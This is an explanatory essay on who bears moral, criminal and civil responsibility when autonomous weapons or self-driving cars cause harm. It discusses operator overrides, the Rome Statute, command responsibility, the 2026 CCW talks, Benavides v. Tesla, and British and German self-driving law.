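- A culpability gap exists if nobody fairly deserves blame for the harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved can't explain to those affected what they did and why.
- A public accountability gap exists if officials can't explain it to the public.
- An active responsibility gap exists if the people who build and use a machine don't know what they ought to do to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to do it.

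The advisor is most useful against the last of these, because it informs operators of their duties while they can still act on them. Good records help with explanations. Neither the advisor nor the records can make an innocent person culpable, so some culpability gaps may have to stay open.

Another possibility is to blame the robot. Champagne and Tonkens discuss a proposal by Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven to reprogram robots that do wrong, perhaps after making them able to suffer. Reprogramming might prevent further crimes, but it wouldn't punish anyone for what had already happened. Courts do punish companies, which can't suffer either, but Champagne and Tonkens point out that a fine works by hurting the people who own the company or work for it. A robot that truly suffered might be a fair target for punishment. But Sparrow observes that we would then have to care about its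 death as we do about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war.

### When the operator orders the robot to act

A positive override seems to close the gap, because the operator appears to have both the knowledge and the control that Matthias requires. The robot has refused and given a reason, and the operator could let the refusal stand but orders the attack anyway. Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility when they use such systems to extend their own will, and an override looks like a clear example.

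The operator's responsibility is less clear when the robot has misinformed them. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if an icon is wrong, it is uncertain how far the pilot is responsible for the result. An operator who overrides one of a robot's judgements usually still relies on others. At the cemetery, the operator disregards the rule about cultural sites but may trust a screen that shows only fighters in the area. If the robot has failed to detect the mourner, the operator has knowingly attacked a cemetery but did not know the attack would kill a mourner.

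This is only a partial excuse. People visit cemeteries, so anyone who sets aside a rule that protects visitors should expect mourners and look carefully for them.

The excuse is stronger if the robot's error has nothing to do with the rule. Suppose the map is out of date and the operator confirms this before lifting the prohibition, but the robot has also mistaken a group of farmers for fighters. The operator checked the map and may have had no reason to doubt the identification. The people who built or tested the recognition software might be to blame, if they were careless. If nobody was careless, nobody deserves blame for the farmers' deaths, even though a person gave the order. An operator who overrides the robot should therefore answer for what they knew and for what a careful person in their position would have checked, but not for everything that follows.

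### When the operator does not press stop

An operator who could have given a negative override but didn't is harder to judge, because the robot's log may look the same whether the operator agreed with the attack, hesitated or was watching another screen.

If the operator understood that the robot was about to kill mourners, knew the stop button would prevent it and let the attack go ahead, doing nothing was a choice. The operator also had control in Himmelreich's sense, since pressing the button would have prevented the attack. Letting the attack happen may be almost as bad as ordering it, because the operator had accepted the job of preventing such attacks. On Kiener's account, the operator clearly had a duty to guard against the harm, but philosophers disagree about whether failing to prevent something counts as causing it.

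If twenty seconds was too short to make sense of the picture, the operator had a working button but no good reason to press it. Matthias argues that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. Himmelreich's definition of control covers only whether the button works, so it doesn't rule out holding this operator responsible. But responsibility also depends on what the operator could have known, and in that case the operator doesn't meet this condition.

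Other operators have enough time but don't notice what is happening. Some philosophers trace responsibility for such a lapse back to an earlier choice. The operator of Uber's test car chose to look at a phone, so on this view she was responsible for failing to see Elaine Herzberg in time.

Tracing doesn't work as well for an operator whose mind wandered. The operator may have signed a promise to stay alert through an eight-hour shift of watching a robot work without error, but few people could keep that promise, and whoever wrote it into the job should have known that.

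## Who is accountable under the law of armed conflict

An inattentive operator may deserve some blame, but a court is unlikely to convict them of a war crime. International law reserves criminal punishment for a fairly narrow set of acts and leaves other harm to military discipline, claims between states, and the checks armies make before adopting a weapon. Diplomats wrote most of these rules for human soldiers with ordinary weapons, and some of them are a poor fit for a robot that makes decisions.

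### Individual criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains the most influential modern list of war crimes. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the court. They try their own soldiers under national law, which covers much of the same conduct.

A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court must prove that the accused committed, ordered or helped with a crime listed in the Rome Statute, and had the required state of mind. Under Article 30 of the statute, this normally means intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. A commander who knowingly takes a risk of killing civilians would usually not meet this standard. Other courts have required less.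 The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who besieged Sarajevo, over attacks on civilians.

The two crimes that matter most for robots are deliberately attacking civilians and attacking a lawful target while knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The Rome Statute lists the second as a crime only in wars between states, so the International Criminal Court couldn't use it to charge someone who bombed Taliban fighters at a funeral during an insurgency.

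The court tries only human beings, and the law treats a robot as a weapon. This works well when someone deliberately sends a robot to kill civilians, but less well when nobody intended the harm. Suppose again that a robot misidentifies one target in 200. A commander who orders 1,000 attacks can be more than 99% sure that at least one will hit the wrong people, but can't tell which. Courts normally judge attacks one at a time, and for any single attack the commander knows only of a 0.5% risk. If judges added the risks together instead, they might also have to convict many artillery officers, who order many attacks that each carry a small risk.

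### Superior orders

An operator may plead that a superior ordered the override. Under Article 33, this is a defence only if the operator had a legal duty to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". The Nuremberg tribunal's charter was stricter, as following orders could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime.

A robot's refusal would weaken the defence, because the operator would have seen on the screen which rule the attack would break. But a refusal is good evidence only if the robot is usually right.

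Operators can't plead superior orders on the ground that a robot recommended the attack, since a machine has no authority to command anyone. A better defence is mistake of fact. Article 32 excuses a factual mistake if the person therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. If a robot labels a farmer a "combatant" and the operator believes the label, the operator doesn't intend to kill a civilian. The statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so this defence also protects operators who trusted the label carelessly.

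### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to prove all of the following about a military commander:

- Forces under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control, committed a crime that the court can try.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
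- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or were about to.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

Command responsibility is attractive for autonomous weapons because, under its "should have known" standard, a careless commander can be guilty. Civilian superiors, such as the head of an intelligence agency that flies armed drones, get more protection. They can be guilty only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

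A robot can't be a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the word "forces" for military commanders, which in ordinary English might include machines, but those forces must have committed a crime. A robot can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A commander also can't punish a robot or send it for trial. Lawyers could extend the doctrine to machines by analogy, but criminal courts are rightly reluctant to create new crimes that way.

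Because the operator is a subordinate, a commander who should have known that the operator was using overrides to commit war crimes, and did nothing, may also be guilty. As an army transfers more decisions from operators to robots, commanders have fewer human crimes to answer for, even if just as many civilians die.

Distance may also affect what counts as a reasonable measure. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding from another country. A commander of distant robots might make the same argument, but could often stop all of them with one message, which Bemba could hardly have done with his troops.

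### State responsibility

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when soldiers exceed their orders, and the state can be responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. A robot's actions are therefore fairly easy to attribute, because the state is responsible for the forces that launched it.

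Proving a breach is harder. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Under Article 57, they must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm may be excessive. This is the closest the laws of war come to requiring a negative override. But a state can take every feasible precaution and still kill civilians by mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law.

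Victims also have few ways to enforce state responsibility. They usually depend on their own government to make a claim, and international courts generally need both states' consent. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the highly automated Aegis air defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility. The settlement ended the case before the court ruled on who was at fault.

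In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed requiring states to pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted with criminal intent. This would help victims most in cases where criminal law can't, but states would still have to accept the rule.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

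A review can prevent harm, but it doesn't punish anyone. No international body checks the results, and states rarely publish them. It is also harder for reviewers to know what they are reviewing when planners change a robot's rules before every mission and engineers update its software. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the broad definition that governments adopted in September might require states to review a network's separate sensors and analysis software, because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon. It isn't clear that governments intended this.

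### Four cases

Assume in each of the following cases that two states are at war and both have joined the Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I.

- **Positive override.** A robot refuses to bomb two junior fighters at a funeral and warns that forty mourners are standing beside them. The operator, on a superior's orders, joins that superior in authorising the attack, and most of the mourners die.
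- **Unused stop button.** The robot fails to detect the mourners and begins an attack by itself. The operator can see them for twenty seconds and does nothing.
- **Unnoticeable mistake.** The robot labels farmers carrying tools as fighters and fires two seconds later. Careful testing had given no sign of the fault.
- **Encoding error.** An engineer enters 20 metres instead of 200 in the rule on cultural landmarks. Three years later, the robot bombs a truck beside a shrine and kills a large group of pilgrims.

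| Route | Positive override | Unused stop button | Unnoticeable mistake | Encoding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal liability | Succeeds against the operator and the superior | Doubtful, even if the operator understood the danger | Fails | Fails unless the error was deliberate |
| Superior orders as a defence | Fails if the order was manifestly unlawful | Relevant only if someone ordered the operator not to intervene | Not needed | Not needed |
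| Command responsibility | Succeeds against higher commanders who should have known and did nothing | Fails unless the operator's inaction was a crime | Fails | Fails |
| State responsibility | Succeeds | Succeeds if the danger was apparent in time | Doubtful | Probably succeeds if feasible checks would have found the error |
| Weapon review | Little help | Might have shown that operators needed more time | Little help | Should have caught the error |

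The positive override is the easiest case because the warning proves that the operator and the superior knew about the mourners. Killing so many people to hit two junior fighters would be clearly excessive. Arkin's design reports each positive override to military lawyers, so a general who heard from them about several similar attacks could hardly deny having had reason to know.

Breaking the robot's cultural-landmark rule is not itself a crime, because the rule is stricter than the law. The same override might be lawful if there were fifty fighters and one mourner.

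When the operator doesn't press stop, the prosecutor has to show that failing to prevent an attack can amount to committing it. The negotiators of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but dropped it, so the law on this point is uncertain. A military prosecutor could bring a lesser charge, such as dereliction of duty, which US service members can commit through neglect, without any intent to harm civilians. That charge would fail if twenty seconds was too short for a reasonable person to act.

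Nobody commits a crime in the case of the farmers, because nobody knew or should have known that the robot was wrong. After the first such attack, a commander who keeps using the robot without an investigation can no longer call the next mistake unforeseeable, and the state will struggle to show that it took feasible precautions. The Patriot shootdowns, which came ten days apart, raised a similar issue, but the victims were allied airmen, and the laws of war mainly protect civilians and the enemy.

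The engineer who typed the wrong distance was careless, and war crimes law contains no offence of careless programming. Even if the engineer made the error deliberately, a prosecutor would have to connect it to a war that may not have begun at the time. The stronger case is against the state, which adopted the robot and whose forces launched it. Testers would have found the error if they had placed a simulated truck 100 metres from a shrine.

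### Whether accountability would be lacking

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sets out the campaigners' case about weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It accepts that a person who deliberately uses such a weapon to kill civilians would be guilty. But if the weapon itself makes an unlawful choice, it can't be guilty, its operator lacks the necessary intent, and its commander may have had no way to predict or prevent what it did. Civil claims would face immunity and problems of proof. The paper also rejects no-fault compensation as a full answer, because money alone would not deter crimes or express condemnation. Sparrow makes the philosophical argument for this accountability gap.

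Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

Several military lawyers think the accountability gap is small or doesn't exist. Michael Schmitt, who has taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that people still decide how to program an autonomous weapon and when to launch it, and can be held responsible for both decisions. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, made a similar case in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016). Military discipline supports their argument, because armies can punish carelessness, disobedience and poor supervision that fall well short of war crimes. Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint in March 2026.

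The US attack on the hospital in Kunduz supports both positions. In 2016 the US military announced administrative discipline for 16 people, including a general. It found violations of the laws of war but no war crime, because the people involved did not know they were attacking a hospital. The military therefore held people to account without proof of intent. But it had investigated itself, the penalties included reprimands and removal from command, and nobody faced a court-martial.

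The military lawyers are persuasive about positive overrides, where a person makes the decision after a warning, and they are right that ordinary weapons also kill civilians by mistake without anyone going to prison. The campaigners are more persuasive about the farmers' case, in which neither a war crimes prosecutor nor a disciplinary board has anyone to charge. How much this matters depends partly on how common such cases become. If robots take over many decisions that soldiers now make, armies will need to show that the robots make fewer mistakes, or the number of deaths for which nobody is held accountable will rise.

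### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

Relatives of the dead might sue the company that built the robot. In the United States, the federal government is immune from most claims over combat and over injuries abroad, and courts have extended some protection to its suppliers.

The main precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

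- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

For a robot, the manufacturer's defence depends heavily on whether the error was in the approved specification or in the company's work. If the Pentagon approved a distance of 20 metres, the manufacturer has a good defence. If the Pentagon specified 200 metres and the company's engineer typed 20, the robot did not conform to the specification and the defence fails. This distinction is harder to apply to a learned perception system, because nobody specifies in advance how it will tell a shovel from a rifle. The families might argue that the specifications were too imprecise to protect the company.

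Relatives who sue could still lose because the deaths happened in combat. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in making the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, even though the US warship had fired at an airliner by mistake. This reasoning is less convincing when a company has departed from the military's instructions, because the military then never chose to accept the danger.

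### Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's bill

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment and controls that trained operators can understand. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and obey the laws of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also applies the Pentagon's principle that its personnel remain responsible for weapons that use AI.

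These duties give a disciplinary board a standard for judging conduct, but they don't guarantee an effective override. The directive doesn't require an operator to watch every attack, and it doesn't set a minimum time for pressing stop. It is also an internal policy, so a dead farmer's family can't sue under it. The update the president ordered in June 2026 could change any of these requirements.

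Congress has considered writing stricter rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add detail that the directive lacks. Weapons would have to:

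- allow human operators to supervise them and give those operators adequate monitoring data;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might allow an otherwise unnoticeable mistake to serve as a warning about the next. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft largely supports lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

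The requirement for manual control may let an operator fire a weapon that has refused to fire, which would preserve the positive override that Arkin's group suggested leaving out. Engineers could also read the requirement more narrowly, as a way to bring back a malfunctioning weapon. These provisions were only a committee's draft, and to become law they had to pass both houses of Congress and be signed by the president.

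### The expert group's text

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement but is not itself a treaty.

In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that the report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, not by its purpose or primary function. A robot with a stop button can therefore still qualify, because it can attack when nobody presses the button.

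Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that governments were considering in the group's work, people and states would remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States would have to keep autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command and investigate possible violations. To support this, they should provide controls that operators can understand and train people in what the weapon can and can't do. When the chair presented the adopted report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he confirmed that it included measures on responsibility and accountability.

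The December draft stated that governments should ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the clause even if its operator could not stop it during that hour. The draft also had no rule on positive overrides. It would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, but a person could still have widened the mission, within the limits of the laws of war.

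Human control was still in dispute in the final week. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep the measures on deactivation and a responsible chain of command. It also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". The group instead settled on "control and human judgment". Critics feared that this could allow a machine to exercise the control, but according to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the wording because the text made clear that humans would exercise it.

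The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 explains how Pakistan defined judgment and control (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision, for example by halting an attack. By these definitions, the operator at the cemetery may have had control but no time for judgment.

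The adopted report omits several safeguards that were in earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the removed references as design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does not list deactivation among the cuts. 한겨레21 adds that the group dropped a limit on how many attacks a weapon could make by itself and a requirement to review significant modifications.

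Losing traceability matters most for deciding who was at fault. According to 한겨레21, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative replied with definitions, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. That is close to what an investigator would need after an override, and to the records the Senate committee wanted American weapons to keep.

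Governments also disagree about what the remaining text requires. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control. Russia told the later preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute, and it called for negotiations on a binding protocol.

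### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Most participants wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, according to Jurist, a legal news service. But the convention decides by consensus, so opposition from countries including Russia and the United States blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

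*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was cut back on the final night. Around 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

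The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then write a treaty without the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

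## Who is liable under civil law

Courts routinely hear claims over road deaths but often turn away the relatives of people killed in combat. In a civil case, the claimant only has to show that their account is more likely true than not, and can win without proving that anyone meant harm or committed a crime. It also matters who can pay, and an employer generally pays for harm that its staff carelessly cause at work. If a hospital operator carelessly overrode a delivery robot and it injured a patient, the patient would normally sue the hospital, whatever the operator had signed.

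### Negligence, defects and shared fault

People are negligent if they owe others a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care and cause harm as a result. Drivers owe this duty to everyone on or near the road. A company that tests self-driving cars owes it too, so a claimant could point to a safety driver who was watching television or to managers who never checked the recordings. But the claimant has to identify a careless decision, which is difficult when the fault lies in software that hundreds of people wrote.

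Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant still has to prove the defect, which may be a manufacturing error in a particular item, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. An override complicates both tests. Most drivers don't expect a car to brake while they are pressing the accelerator, but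 a manufacturer can foresee that some will press it while looking at something else.

Often both the operator and the manufacturer are at fault. Suppose a crash causes losses of $1 million, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the driver and 30% to the manufacturer. If each has to pay only its own share, the manufacturer owes $300,000, and the victim may never collect the other $700,000 if the driver has no money. If the law makes them jointly liable, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover $700,000 from the driver.

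### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, would help on the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what happened next and which facts the two sides disputed.

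Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph away from highways. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It went through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

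McGee gave a positive override, because he made the car go faster than its rules allowed. He only had to press the accelerator, without entering a code, involving a second person or accepting responsibility. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert but no stated reason.

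The override was also partial. McGee had taken over the speed and left the steering to the car. Even afterwards, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled the emergency braking, so a driver could hardly be expected to work it out on the road. An operator who overrides one function of a robot needs to know which others are still working.

Tesla recorded McGee's repeated misuse of Autopilot but did not significantly restrict his use of it. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattentive driving. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered another. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers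 switch it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that reacting to stop signs was his job, not the car's. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

McGee had settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, but that driver was also a claimant. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this was the first case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon had not bought the car, read its manual or accepted its terms of use.

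Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, but let the jury decide whether the design was defective and whether the warnings were inadequate. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom ruled McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible. She also noted that drivers might find it hard to learn Autopilot's risks from a manual on a touchscreen.

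The claimants argued that a safer car would have had three features that this one lacked:

- It would have refused to run Autopilot on roads that the system was not designed for.
- It would have used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.
- It would have braked automatically for hazards outside its lane.

Fortune (2025) reported that they also faulted the car for detecting the Tahoe without warning McGee.

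Tesla (2025) replied in its request for a new trial that no car on sale in 2019 had all these features or would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It called McGee the sole cause of the crash because he had overridden the car's safety features. The Chamber of Commerce added that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard and might then be hit from behind.

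Tesla's strongest argument is that Autopilot may not have caused the crash. The claimants' experts conceded that if the car had refused to run Autopilot on Card Sound Road, McGee could still have sped and might still have reached for his phone. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But people are probably more willing to take their eyes off the road when the car is steering, and a manufacturer that has logged 23 lockouts can't claim the next lapse was unexpected. The car was doing 62 mph because of McGee's override, but that doesn't explain why the system gave him no audible warning when it had detected the Tahoe.

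On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). That left 67% for McGee. Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, for example, and 33% of that is $23.1 million. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's full bill:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
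|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, split between them | $200 million |
| Total | about $243 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so the jury did not have to match them to the claimants' losses. Some researchers who study blame expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake. This jury assigned the driver twice as much blame as the manufacturer but still imposed heavy punitive damages on the manufacturer.

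### The missing crash data

The two sides also fought over the car's record of the crash. After a collision, a Tesla packages its sensor and Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. The claimants began asking for the data in May 2023, and Tesla told them it had no snapshot from McGee's car. In October 2024 both sides inspected the car's computers. The claimants' experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* credits the discovery to a hacker known online as @greentheonly.

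In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the judge found that Tesla had the data all along and was negligent in failing to find it, but she was not persuaded that the company had withheld it wilfully. She refused to treat the alleged defect as proven and ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused. Electrek (2025), in an account highly critical of Tesla, went further than the judge and described years of deception.

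The dispute came up again at the trial. According to Tesla, the judge ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the claimants' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla argues that this unfairly prejudiced the jury and justifies a new trial.

Owners may need the data stored in a crashed car as much as victims do. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla drivers to ask their insurers to keep a wrecked car until investigators have established what happened. An insurer that scraps the car may destroy the only copy of the data outside the manufacturer's control.

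### The appeal

In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution caps punitive damages at the amount of the compensation, about $43 million.

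If the appeals court decides that McGee was the sole cause, manufacturers in Florida will have a good defence whenever an operator has overridden the machine. If it only reduces the punitive damages, an override will remain one factor for a jury to weigh.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Autopilot only assisted McGee, who was legally the driver throughout. By contrast, the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that drive themselves for part or all of a journey. The government may authorise such a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the Act ties safety to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

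While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge this person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, including insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

The car can hand the driving back with a "transition demand", which gives the person a set period in which to take control. Responsibility then moves in stages:

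| Stage | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The authorised company |
| The car has issued a demand and the period is still running | The authorised company |
| The period has ended and the person has not taken over | The person loses the immunity, but the company still answers for whether the car coped safely |
| The person has taken control | The person, as an ordinary driver |

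The person must be able to notice the demand to take over and have enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to handle a lack of response safely, for example by stopping. Someone who sleeps through a demand may therefore face prosecution, but that doesn't excuse the company if the car drives into a queue of traffic. This is fairer to operators than terms of use that oblige a driver to be ready to take over at any moment. Its fairness still depends on how long the person has to respond, because ten seconds may be enough on an empty motorway but too short in a snowstorm.

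In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect in the software before being paid.

The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that would mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when it has no authorisation. Using a name such as "Autopilot" might breach that rule.

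Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit system so that companies could start pilots of self-driving taxis and buses in 2026. For now, someone using an assistance system in a private car in Britain is still the driver.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle meets an obstacle that it can't legally pass, such as a van blocking a lane beside a solid white line, it stops in a safe place and proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor then assesses the proposal and may approve it.

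German law also limits this positive override. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and put itself in a "minimal-risk condition", usually by stopping safely. No second person can force it to proceed. This resembles the scheme by Slavkovik and colleagues, in which a user can't override a refusal that protects other people. Both work only if the machine detects the danger. The German rule might not have stopped the Waymo car in Austin that drove past a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer, because the car was relying on the assistant's description of the scene.

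The supervisor may be liable for carelessness, but a victim can usually claim from the vehicle's keeper, who is strictly liable for harm the vehicle causes in operation. The limit on this strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million when a self-driving function caused the harm, twice the ordinary limit. The keeper must also insure the supervisor's liability, which protects both the supervisor and the victim because few supervisors could pay such a sum.

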